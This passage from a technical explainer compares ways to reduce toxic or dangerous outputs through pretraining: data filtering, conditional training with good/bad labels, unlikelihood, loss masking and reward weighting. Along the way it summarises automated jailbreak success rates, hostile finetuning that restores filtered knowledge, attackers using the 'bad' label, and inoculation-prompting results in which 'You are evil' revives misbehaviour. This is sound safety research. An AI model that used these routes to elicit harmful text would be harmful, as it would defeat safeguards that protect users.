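Comparing the two models at the same steering setting slightly favors the 4chan model, because steering raises its loss more. It is fairer to compare them at a similar loss. Weak steering of the 4chan model gives about the same toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts as medium steering of the clean model (20.09 against 20.41), with a lower loss and much lower toxicity on ToxiGen. But medium steering of the 4chan model is no better on RealToxicityPrompts than strong steering of the clean model, at nearly the same loss. The 4chan model's advantage is therefore large on ToxiGen but limited to weak steering on RealToxicityPrompts.

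The benefit extends beyond steering. Li and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that finetunes a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Afterwards, the clean model scored 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, barely lower than before, while the score of the model with 10% 4chan text fell to 13.02. The difference was much smaller with supervised finetuning, where the clean model scored 28.00 and the 4chan model 25.78.

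More toxic text helped only up to a point. After direct preference optimisation, toxicity was 13.19 with 15% 4chan text and 15.97 with 20%. Steering also worked best at around 10%, though Li and colleagues say developers should find the right share by experiment. The 10% figure should not be taken as a recommendation for ordinary corpora, because a tenth of the text coming from one abusive forum is much larger than the 0.6% of C4 that scores as toxic.

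They also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using an automated search for wording that gets a model to comply. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is only 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

The 4chan models were trained on more text in total, which may explain some of their modest improvement in general knowledge but wouldn't easily explain why their toxicity is so much easier to remove. The evidence against deleting toxic text is therefore fairly good for developers who will correct the model afterwards, but the first row of the table supports deleting it for anyone who plans to use the base model as it is.

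### Removing knowledge and removing manners

The argument for deletion is that nobody can directly elicit text that a model never learned. Post-training usually leaves the underlying ability in place, so a determined user can often recover it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for models with downloadable weights, notes that existing post-training safeguards have often failed to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile finetuning.

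In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, deleted those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch. They filtered a larger pool of text so that the filtered corpus would have as many documents as the unfiltered one, without repeats.

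Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. This effect is modest, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. Performance on prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly at that threshold. Chen and colleagues did not test whether finetuning could restore what the filter had removed.

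They also found that a better classifier doesn't always make a better filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was their best classifier on artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. When they used it to double-check the documents that a small classifier had flagged, the resulting filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge at all. They suspect this is because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

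Rathi and Radford tested hostile finetuning. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical ability to their largest model after token removal as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as resistant as the erasure method.

They also tested whether a model can refuse to discuss a subject it never learned, by training models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens replaced declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

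This seems to contradict the finding that filtering makes toxicity harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary vocabulary. "Worthless" and "idiot" both appear in harmless sentences, so a model that has never seen an insult will still know the words but lack experience of how people combine them to hurt someone. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models in a further test could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

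Filtering is therefore better for removing knowledge than for making a model polite. Deleting instructions for a weapon is meant to leave the model unable to give them, and no later use depends on the model knowing them. Insults are deleted to make the model polite, but politeness includes recognizing when a user is being abusive or when the model's own draft would offend. Deleting insults also doesn't make the model unable to insult people, as the 41% in the last row of Welbl and colleagues' results shows.

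Of the three tasks in the 2023 comparison, toxicity and Python style concern how a model writes, while personal information is closer to knowledge. A model can't reproduce a phone number that wasn't in its training data, except by chance, but it can repeat one that a user puts in the prompt. Filtering out dangerous knowledge has the same limit. Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that document filtering fails when the missing information arrives in the prompt, for example from a search tool. They recommend combining filtering with safeguards added after pretraining.

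Rewriting harmful text, like deleting it, can keep a model from imitating it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites some unsafe web text into safer accounts of the same subject.

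## Conditional training: labelling text with its score

Conditional training keeps the text that a filter would delete and marks it instead. Korbak and colleagues put a label token in front of every segment: "good" if the segment's preference score reached a threshold $t$, and "bad" if it did not. They then trained the model on the labelled text by ordinary log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta\left(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots\right)$$

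Here $c^i$ is the label of segment $x^i$. To generate text, they gave the model a "good" label and let it continue.

For toxicity, the threshold corresponds to a toxicity probability of 0.00056, so the cycling post becomes:

| Label | Segment |
|---|---|
| good | The cable frays where it enters the housing. |
| bad | Anyone who missed that is a worthless idiot. |
| good | Replace the cable and the housing together. |

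The model still learns to write the insult, but only after "bad". It also learns to predict the labels, because they are tokens too. The probability of a labelled sentence is the probability of the label given the earlier text, times the probability of the sentence given the earlier text and the label. The first factor is the model's forecast of whether the next sentence will score well. Generating a sentence after the "good" label uses the second factor.

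The "bad" label covers far more than insults. Korbak and colleagues explained in a forum reply about the experiments that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" label. They were probably describing the toxicity task, because the other two tasks used a threshold of zero, so every sentence without a detection and every line without a violation counted as good.

### What an ideal learner writes after "good"

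Let $p(x)$ be the probability that segment $x$ comes next in the corpus, given the text before it. By Bayes' rule, a model that learned the labelled corpus perfectly would continue from "good" with

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

This is the corpus distribution, reweighted by each segment's probability of being good.

Suppose an opening has ten equally common continuations, eight good and two insults. A model that imitates the data gives each a probability of 0.1. The label depends only on the segment, so $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is 1 for the eight good continuations and 0 for the two insults, and $p(\text{good})$ is 0.8. After the label "good", each good continuation has a probability of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 and the insults have a probability of 0. After "bad", each insult has a probability of 0.5.

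The good continuations keep their relative proportions. If one was three times as common as another, it still is, even if the rarer one has a slightly better score.

The model reproduces the scorer's errors. If the scorer misses one of the two insults, nine continuations get the "good" label, and 11% of what the model writes after that label is insulting, compared with 20% under imitation.

The 2023 toxicity model can't have come close to this ideal. The threshold was so strict that an ideal learner conditioned on "good" would give zero probability to most ordinary opening sentences, which would make its KL divergence from GPT-3 infinite. The real model's divergence was the lowest of the five alternatives to imitation. A small network probably can't tell a sentence that scores 0.0005 from one that scores 0.0006, so it learns a softer rule, in which "good" makes clearly toxic text much less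 likely but still allows most harmless text.

### The same target as filtering, by another route

With unlimited text, a sentence filter and a "good" label with the same threshold would produce the same distribution over opening sentences, but with a limited corpus the results can differ. According to the same forum discussion, the 2023 filter for toxicity kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, so the filtered model trained on them about four times, while the conditional model trained on the whole corpus once. The conditional model could therefore use what it learned about grammar, facts and vocabulary from "bad" text when generating text after the "good" label.

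Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed the equivalent choice for agents that learn from recorded attempts at a task, which is whether to imitate only the highest-scoring attempts or to train on all of them, labelled with their scores, and then condition on a high score. They expect conditioning to do better when low-scoring attempts still contain useful information. In a corpus where 95% of sentences are "bad", most of the useful information must be in those sentences. They also note that conditioning may take a larger model, because the model has to learn how behaviour varies with the score.

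Filtering out the cycling post also removes the only example of calm advice following an insult. Conditional training keeps that example and labels the advice "good", which trains the model to respond well to bad text. This should help when a user's prompt is abusive.

### Labels in training and labels in use

Earlier methods usually labelled whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each segment worked substantially better, probably because a document's label is wrong for many of its sentences. The cycling post would be labelled "bad" as a whole, so the model would learn to associate its cable advice with a label that is never used to start generation.

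Korbak et al. left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly reduced KL divergence from GPT-3 and barely affected misalignment. They guess that this helped because GPT-3's text has no labels, so it differs too much from the training text of a model trained only on labelled sentences.

Sampling departed further from training. For prose, the researchers supplied a single "good" at the start and then blocked both labels by setting their probability to zero, so later sentences had no label. For code, they blocked only "bad", so the model could write "good" before each new line, and they deleted these labels afterwards. On the HumanEval programming problems, they blocked both labels.

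Labelling every sentence matters because an ideal learner would treat an unlabelled sentence as a random draw from the corpus, which is what it was in training. Suppose 20% of sentences are bad, regardless of what comes before them. A model that imitated the corpus without labels would put at least one bad sentence in 49% of its three-sentence texts. A single "good" label at the start would affect only the first sentence, reducing the figure to 36%. A "good" label before every sentence would reduce it to zero.

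On toxicity, the average misalignment score of the real samples fell by more than a factor of ten, a much bigger improvement than the example allows. Harmless sentences tend to follow harmless sentences, which explains some of the improvement, and the model probably also learned to apply the first label to the whole passage. The objective doesn't guarantee either effect. The samples were short, and a longer text would give the model more chances to drift away from harmless text. Inserting "good" before each sentence would match training more closely.

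### From control codes to reward tokens

Labelling text to control a model is an older idea. *CTRL* (2019) presents a language model trained on raw text with a *control code* in front, so it learns the distribution of text given the code. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used it as a baseline.

Most of these codes describe where a text came from. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces the Wikipedia code to English Wikipedia and the Opinion code to a section of Reddit where people debate their views. The code for reviews can also take a high or low rating, which *Plug and Play Language Models* used to produce positive and negative text. A rating resembles a preference score, but it records what a reviewer thought of a product, and a one-star review can still be good writing.

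In reinforcement learning, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the *return*, the total reward an agent collects, as the label. In *Decision Transformer*, they trained a model on sequences of states, actions and returns, then had it generate actions conditioned on the return they wanted. The model matched or beat the leading methods of its kind on Atari games and other standard tasks. Korbak and colleagues say their own method mirrors this one, with sentences in place of actions and "good" in place of a high return.

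*Quark* (2022) brought reward labels to the detoxification of language models. It adds $K$ new tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for each level of reward, and puts one of them in front of the prompt. Conditional training can therefore use more than two labels. It can also use more than one kind of score. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reweighting for agents with several rewards, each with its own target value. A corpus could likewise carry separate labels for toxicity, privacy and code quality.

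### Where conditioning on a score fails

Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that conditioning on a high return can go wrong even with unlimited data. Their formula for the resulting behaviour is the Bayes' rule expression above, with an action in place of the segment and a target return in place of "good".

Conditioning on a high return can fail when returns depend partly on luck. Suppose one action always earns 0.99, while another earns 1 in one attempt out of a hundred and 0 otherwise, and the recorded attempts use both equally. Every attempt that earned 1 used the second action, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses that action and earns 0.01 on average. Conditioning on 0.99 would solve the problem here, but sometimes no target does. Suppose instead that one action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the records, while another succeeds 10% of the time and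 makes up the other 90%. Each accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success picks the better action only half the time.

Luck is hardly a problem for the 2023 scorers, because they compute the score from the text itself. It would matter if the label recorded something outside the text, such as whether a particular reader liked an answer. Reliable answers that few people write would then get too little weight, as in the second example.

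The data must also contain enough examples with the desired score, a requirement known as coverage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this using recorded random walks of a simulated point on a plane. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recorded walk had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned models never learned to get one. The models did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

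For text, coverage depends heavily on whether the labels apply to whole documents or to single sentences. If 80% of sentences are good and independent of one another, only 1.2% of 20-sentence documents are good throughout. A model that needed entirely good documents would have few to learn from, while one with a label on each sentence could use 80% of the text. This may be another reason why labels per segment did better. Coverage could still be poor in some contexts, such as replies to a page of abuse, few of which are polite.

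The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls *trajectory stitching* the central limitation of decision transformers. Stitching means combining good parts of different recorded attempts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned methods can't do this in general, because each return describes a whole attempt. Sentence labels avoid most of this difficulty, since a good sentence keeps its label even if the rest of its document is bad.

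A drawback of labelling each sentence separately is that the label doesn't reflect what comes next. "I don't want to be rude" is harmless in itself but often precedes something rude. A return would score such a sentence lower because it includes later rewards. Conditional training therefore teaches a model to write acceptable sentences, but not to avoid those that tend to lead to unacceptable ones.

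Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return-conditioning is unlikely to be a general solution but is promising where outcomes are nearly deterministic and the data are good. Scored text meets the first condition well. As for data quality, the model is limited by the best text in its corpus, which is less of a problem for politeness than for, say, mathematical proof.

### What labels change inside a model

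More recent experiments with other kinds of label give some evidence of how conditioning works. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model could work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster, and prompting the finished model with a suitable address reduced harmful output. A label can therefore improve what a model learns from text as well as control what it writes, though the paper does not explain the mechanism behind the speedup.

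Labels can also keep a model from learning to infer the same information from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial text generated from formal grammars, with and without labels describing how each text was generated. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring this from a short prompt, but did as well as the others when the prompt was longer. A model that always gets a "good" or "bad" label might similarly get less practice at judging the kind of passage from the text alone. The 2023 design reduces this risk, because the model has to predict each label before it sees the sentence.

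*Inoculation prompting* labels bad behaviour during finetuning. The developer trains the model on examples of the behaviour together with an instruction to behave that way, then leaves the instruction out when the model is used. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) finetuned models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond programming. When the training prompt included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the finetuned model did not show this wider misbehaviour under its usual prompts.

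A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, proposes the explanation that a model has little left to learn from the bad examples if the instruction already makes it behave badly before training. As this predicts, models showed less of the bad behaviour after training when the instruction had drawn out more of it beforehand. Such instructions can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to bring out the behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

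A label token in pretraining can't work in quite this way, because it means nothing at first and the model learns its meaning from the text that follows it. But the results support the premise of conditional training, that a model can learn from bad text and associate the bad behaviour with a label, so that it rarely shows that behaviour when the label is absent.

### The model still learns to write the bad text

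*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods based on control tokens train a model to produce harmful text and only suppress it later. An attacker may be able to undo the suppression, especially if the model's weights are public and anyone can choose the label. The paper did not compare its own method with a control-token model, so this objection is not an experimental result.

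Korbak and colleagues confirmed in the forum discussion that their models tend to write toxic text after "bad". Similarly, *Inoculation Prompting* reports that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the misbehaviour in the insecure-code models. Prompts about writing either insecure or secure code also did so to some degree. Cues related to a label can apparently trigger the labelled behaviour too.

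Someone who controls the label can set it to "bad", but the model then behaves roughly like an ordinary base model. If 95% of sentences are labelled "bad", including every toxic one, an ideal learner writes toxic sentences after that label only about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as often as a model trained by plain imitation. This risk is therefore a weak reason to prefer plain imitation, but a stronger reason to prefer methods that never train the model to predict toxic text. The risk would be greater with a looser threshold. If only 1% of sentences were labelled "bad", the label would make the model write text like the worst 1% of the corpus.

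Commenters on the 2023 post proposed several defences. One was to delete the "bad" token before releasing the model, so that an attacker would have to rediscover its *embedding*, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the token. A model the size of GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers for this, and someone with the weights could probably recover them by training on a little toxic text. Another was to block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. A third was to replace half of the "bad" text with random noise, to make the model useless in "bad" mode. Another commenter expected this to damage the "good" mode too, since bad text is kept in the training data because the model learns from it. None of these defences stops an attacker who skips the label and prompts the model with abusive text.

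The main reply to the objection is that training on bad text preserves the model's ability to recognise it, while filtering weakens that ability. To predict labels and write differently after each one, the model must represent the difference between an insult and a blunt remark. Wang and colleagues' own results support the need for exposure to toxic text. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included Reddit posts. Adding the toxic sentences from those posts improved the model's ability to recognise toxicity, but adding only the harmless ones did not.

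But a model can be exposed to text without learning to write it. In the same experiments, models that had toxic sentences in their context but weren't trained to predict them recognised toxicity better than a model trained to predict everything. The reply is therefore a reason to prefer conditional training to filtering, but not to loss masking, which also exposes the model to toxic text without training the model to imitate it.

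### A conditioned predictor or a trained agent

Korbak and colleagues also argue that conditional training may be safer than reinforcement learning for more capable systems. A conditioned model learns to predict high-scoring human text, and its training doesn't push it to find the highest possible score. It learns from a fixed corpus, so it can't influence its own training data. It is trained only to predict the next token, which they hope makes long-term goals less likely. They present these arguments as hypotheses, which experiments on models with 124 million parameters can't test.

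One of the arguments has a precise form. Korbak and colleagues compare conditioning to *quantilization*, which means picking at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of taking the very best. Since $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is never more than 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \le \frac{p(x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

If 5% of sentences are good, the label can make any sentence at most 20 times as likely as it was in the corpus. A bizarre sentence that the scorer wrongly rates as good therefore stays rare if people rarely write it. The limit loosens with length, reaching a factor of 8,000 over three labelled sentences. It also holds only for an ideal learner, and only in contexts where at least 5% of sentences are good.

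The contrast with reinforcement learning is less sharp than it first seems. In his thesis, Korbak shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a very similar distribution, proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\left(R(x)/\beta\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is now the starting model's distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, this is exactly the Bayes' rule expression for conditioning on "inoffensive". The practical differences are that a developer can lower $\beta$ to favour high scores as strongly as they like, and that the model trains on its own output, which makes the scorer's mistakes easier to exploit.

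Korbak argues that staying close to human writing is a safety measure, because nobody can be sure they have specified the right reward. He doesn't expect conditional training to replace later stages. He describes alignment methods as layers, with pretraining providing the starting distribution for finetuning and reinforcement learning. According to the post on the 2023 experiments, reinforcement learning probably needs less feedback than conditional training to produce a deployable assistant, but conditional training could reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed. If reinforcement learning is still used, any safety advantage that depends on avoiding it would apply only to the base model.

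One commenter, sharing what they called hunches from a quick reading, doubted that a model without toxicity was the right goal. They suggested that a model that doesn't represent hostile behaviour might fail to anticipate it and so have trouble steering away from it. The commenter later said they might have misread the paper, and the concern does fit filtering better, since conditional training keeps hostile text in the corpus. It could still apply to what the model predicts after the "good" label. If asked to continue a story in which a character has just been humiliated, the model may then make the characters more polite than real people would be.

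## Unlikelihood, loss masking and reward weighting

Conditional training inserts labels into the corpus and then trains the model to imitate all of it. Unlikelihood, loss masking and reward weighting leave the text as it is and change how much each token counts in training. Korbak and colleagues did not test loss masking in 2023, so the evidence for it comes from later work.

### One weight for each token

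A language model learns through many small updates to its parameters. For each token, the training procedure computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction to move the parameters in to make that token more likely. All the objectives described here use this gradient but multiply it by a weight $w$:

$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \sum_{j} w_j \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(x_j \mid \text{all earlier tokens}\right)$$

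A token with a weight of 2 counts as if it appeared twice. A weight of 0 skips the token, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

| Objective | Weight on a token |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 |
| Loss masking | 1 in good segments, 0 in bad ones |
| Unlikelihood | 1 in good segments, $-\alpha p/(1-p)$ in bad ones |
| Reward-weighted regression | $\exp(R/\beta)$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | $\exp((R-V)/\beta)$ |

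Here $p$ is the probability the model currently gives the token, $R$ is the preference score of its segment, and $V$ is the model's own estimate of that score. The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Filtering can be written the same way, with a weight of 0 on every token of a rejected document.

A weight of 0 makes insults rarer, but only indirectly. In the earlier example with two insults among ten continuations, masking raises the probability of only the eight good ones, and because probabilities must sum to one, the probability of the insults falls. An ideal learner ends up with the same distribution that it would learn to produce after a "good" label.

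The same reasoning applies to any fixed, non-negative weights. An ideal learner gives each continuation a probability proportional to its corpus probability times its weight. A real network doesn't fully achieve this, because it learns the vocabulary and grammar that insults use from harmless sentences and can combine them into insults.

### Unlikelihood pushes hardest on likely tokens

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood to stop models from repeating themselves. When a model trained the ordinary way always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the passage, while raising that of the correct next token as usual.

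Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to bad segments. In those segments, they replaced each token's $\log p$ in the objective with $\alpha \log(1-p)$, which increases as the token becomes less likely. The weight follows from the chain rule, since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla \log(1-p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p$$

The weight is tiny when the model assigns the token a low probability and large when it assigns a high one. The weight somewhat overstates the size of the update, though, because the gradient of $\log p$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. A model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The last two columns below show the size of each objective's gradient with respect to the token's raw score, with $\alpha = 1$.

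| Current probability $p$ | Unlikelihood weight | Push under imitation | Push under unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on tokens the model gives high probability, whereas imitation pushes hardest on those it gives low probability. Unlikelihood is therefore fairly safe to run for a long time, because its push against an insult weakens as the insult becomes less likely. Weighting the imitation loss by a constant −1 would keep rewarding the model for making the insult less likely, without limit.

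The drawback is that the most predictable tokens in a bad sentence are usually its harmless ones. In the cycling post, a model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "a" after "Anyone who missed that is", and then 0.001 to "worthless". The weights would be −0.43 and −0.001, so the penalty on "a" would be more than 400 times as large. Good sentences offset most of this effect, because they contain "a" in many similar places and raise its probability again.

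The repair is incomplete when bad labels are common. Suppose the next token in some context is always "York", and a scorer for personal information flags half of the sentences containing it because they name a place. Loss masking trains on the other half, so the model still learns to predict "York" with certainty. Under unlikelihood with $\alpha = 1$, an ideal learner gives "York" a probability of 0.5, where the gradients of the two loss terms balance, and the remaining probability goes to tokens that never occur there.

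Unlikelihood spreads the probability it removes from a token over the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the two most likely tokens after "is a" are both abusive, lowering the probability of the first therefore raises that of the second. Welleck and colleagues avoided this by also raising the probability of the correct token at the same position. In the 2023 version, the token to avoid is the corpus's own next token, so there is no known correct token to raise in its place.

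Korbak and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for toxicity and personal information but to 0.01 for Python. At 0.01, even a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of only −0.09, so their Python training was close to loss masking. A stronger penalty would probably have hurt, because code is full of highly predictable tokens, such as the colon after `else`, and badly spaced lines contain as many of them as tidy ones.

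In the toxicity task, a sentence counted as bad if its toxicity probability was 0.00078 or more. A slightly stricter threshold in conditional training left only about 5% of sentences labelled "good", so the penalised text probably included a lot of harmless prose. That would help explain why the method's success varied widely between tasks.

### Loss masking keeps bad text as context

Under loss masking, the model is never trained to predict the insult in the cycling post. But the insult stays in the context when the model is trained to predict the next sentence, "Replace the cable and the housing together." To predict that sentence well, the model has to represent what kind of remark came before it. Training changes its internal representation of the insult only in ways that help it predict later, acceptable text.

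So masked text affects what the model learns only if acceptable text follows it. If the post ended with the insult, masking the last sentence would have the same effect as deleting it.

The remaining learning can be a risk or a benefit, depending on the developer's aim. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge and saw it as a risk, because a model with medical tokens in its context may form useful representations of them. Their placeholder method avoids this. A developer working on toxicity, however, might want the model to keep a representation of the toxic text.

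In experiments at OpenAI, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) found in *Surprise Masking* that masking also works well against memorised secrets. They invented 100 private values, such as account IDs and recovery credentials, and spread them over 10,000 of 15,000 code documents. During pretraining, they masked spans to which a public model had assigned low probability, since such a model shouldn't be able to predict a secret that wasn't in its training data.

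Given roughly the first three quarters of each value and 128 attempts to complete it, an attacker recovered 97% of the values from a model trained without masking. The recovery rate fell to 18% at an intermediate masking threshold and 2% at the strictest. Masking the same number of tokens at random left the rate above 90%, probably because each value appeared in about 100 documents, so a random mask covering a fifth of the tokens would still leave about 80 chances to learn it.

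Masks should therefore cover nearly every occurrence of the unwanted text while leaving the rest unmasked. Tyagi and colleagues found that masking more private tokens generally improved privacy, while masking more harmless ones generally reduced what the model learned about the coding library. They also tried a trained detector of personal information, which left performance intact but did little to prevent extraction.

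The same method reduced harmless habits of style, which are closer to the Python task in the 2023 comparison. Ten imaginary programmers each had a quirk, such as adding unnecessary brackets. A task counted as showing the quirk if it appeared in at least one of the model's five samples. Masking during pretraining lowered the share of such tasks from 32% to between 4% and 8%. At a similar level of usefulness, random masking lowered it only to 14 or 15%.

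However, surprise is generally a poor substitute for a preference score. On a benchmark with 82 types of personal information, detection based on surprise achieved an F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.785 for a detector trained for the task. A common insult would be easy for a language model to predict, so masking toxic text still needs a scorer that recognises toxicity.

### Recognising toxic text without learning to write it

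Wang and colleagues argue that label tokens still teach a model to write harmful text, so they tested masking and unlikelihood as alternatives. They call the approach SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). They started from a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had removed toxic text from its corpus, and repeated about the last 4 billion tokens of its training.

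This time, they replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts that had failed the original toxicity filter. The posts contained 212 million tokens, about 5% of the total. A classifier sorted the posts' sentences into three groups: 97 million tokens of harmless text (toxicity scores below 0.0001), 34 million tokens of definitely toxic text (above 0.99) and 81 million tokens in between.

| Model | Harmless | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
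|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Imitation | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Imitation | Imitation | Imitation | 17.41 |
| Masked | Imitation | Masking | Masking | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Imitation | Imitation | Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

The two variants treat the middle group differently because of false positives. When Wang and colleagues also applied unlikelihood to possibly toxic sentences, the model got slightly worse. Masking a harmless sentence by mistake only removes one training example, while applying unlikelihood to it trains the model not to write such sentences. Masking could therefore cover more than half of the Reddit text without harm. Treating the middle group differently also complicates the comparison between the variants, since the unlikelihood model learned to imitate 81 million tokens that the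 masked model did not.

The researchers measured how much toxic text the models wrote by giving them 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective API. This design is stronger than the 2023 one because the classifier that scored the continuations was different from the one that had sorted the training text.

To measure how well each model recognized toxicity, they trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A high score means the information is present in the network, but not that the model would use it when replying.

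The toxic baseline wrote by far the most toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity, and the low-risk baseline was no better at it. Both SLUNG variants recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline while writing much less of it. They were on the Pareto frontier and stayed there after the researchers finetuned all the models on 150,000 instruction-following examples.

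It's unclear why masking would beat imitation at recognition. Perhaps a network that doesn't have to predict the next word of an insult can use more of its capacity to model how the insult affects the rest of the conversation, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

All four retrained models had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83 on ordinary text, so neither variant made the model worse there. On harmless Reddit text, the masked model matched the low-risk baseline, while the unlikelihood model improved on the original OLMo by only about half as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlikelihood moved the model away from anything that resembled Reddit, toxic or not. The weights are consistent with this explanation, since a penalty that falls mostly on predictable words will affect the ordinary phrases that abusive and friendly posts share.

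A smaller experiment varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 to 320 million tokens in a training run of 1 billion tokens. As the amount grew, the masked model got better at recognising toxicity and its own output became only slightly more toxic, while the toxic baseline's output worsened much more. Unlikelihood did well with small amounts of toxic text but benefited less from additional text. The experiment had only one run per setting, so the exact pattern may not hold.

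Masking may also let a model learn facts about something without learning to name it. Wang and colleagues tested this because a developer might want a model to know about copyrighted works without reproducing them. They finetuned OLMo 1B on statements about fictitious authors, treating the authors' names as the bad tokens. They then asked the model questions about those authors and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

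| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Imitation | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often used names because it copied them from the questions. The masked model almost never did, though nothing in its training penalised names. When asked what the invented writer Roshni Rahman was known for, it answered with "She" and gave the right genre. This is probably because other sentences in the training text started with pronouns, and those did receive updates. However, both variants answered at least a fifth fewer questions fully correctly than the model trained by imitation.

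The name results come from finetuning and the toxicity results from the very end of pretraining, when the model could already write well. Wang and colleagues say that training from scratch is the next step and would also be needed to test whether the method makes models harder to jailbreak. Rathi and Radford used loss masking from the start of pretraining, but they aimed to remove a subject, not to keep it recognisable.

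### Reward-weighted regression

Masking and unlikelihood both need a threshold on the preference score. Reward-weighted regression uses the score directly, so a slightly rude sentence loses a little weight and a vicious one loses more. The weight, $\exp(R/\beta)$, comes from formalizing the goal of scoring well without straying too far from the corpus.

Let $p(x)$ now be the probability of text $x$ in the corpus, and $\pi(x)$ its probability under the distribution the developer wants. The aim is to maximise

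$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first sum is the average preference score. The second is a KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the corpus. At the best $\pi$, moving a little probability from one text to another can't improve the total, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every text:

$$R(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)} - \beta = \text{constant}$$

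Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x) \exp\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the target Korbak gives for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with the corpus in place of the starting model.

The remaining step is to train a model to match $\pi^*$. No corpus drawn from $\pi^*$ exists, but a developer can weight each text in the ordinary corpus by $\pi^*(x)/p(x)$, which equals $\exp(R(x)/\beta)$ up to a constant factor. Korbak and colleagues applied this weight to each segment. Reward-weighted regression can only reweight existing texts, unlike reinforcement learning, which trains on text the model generates.

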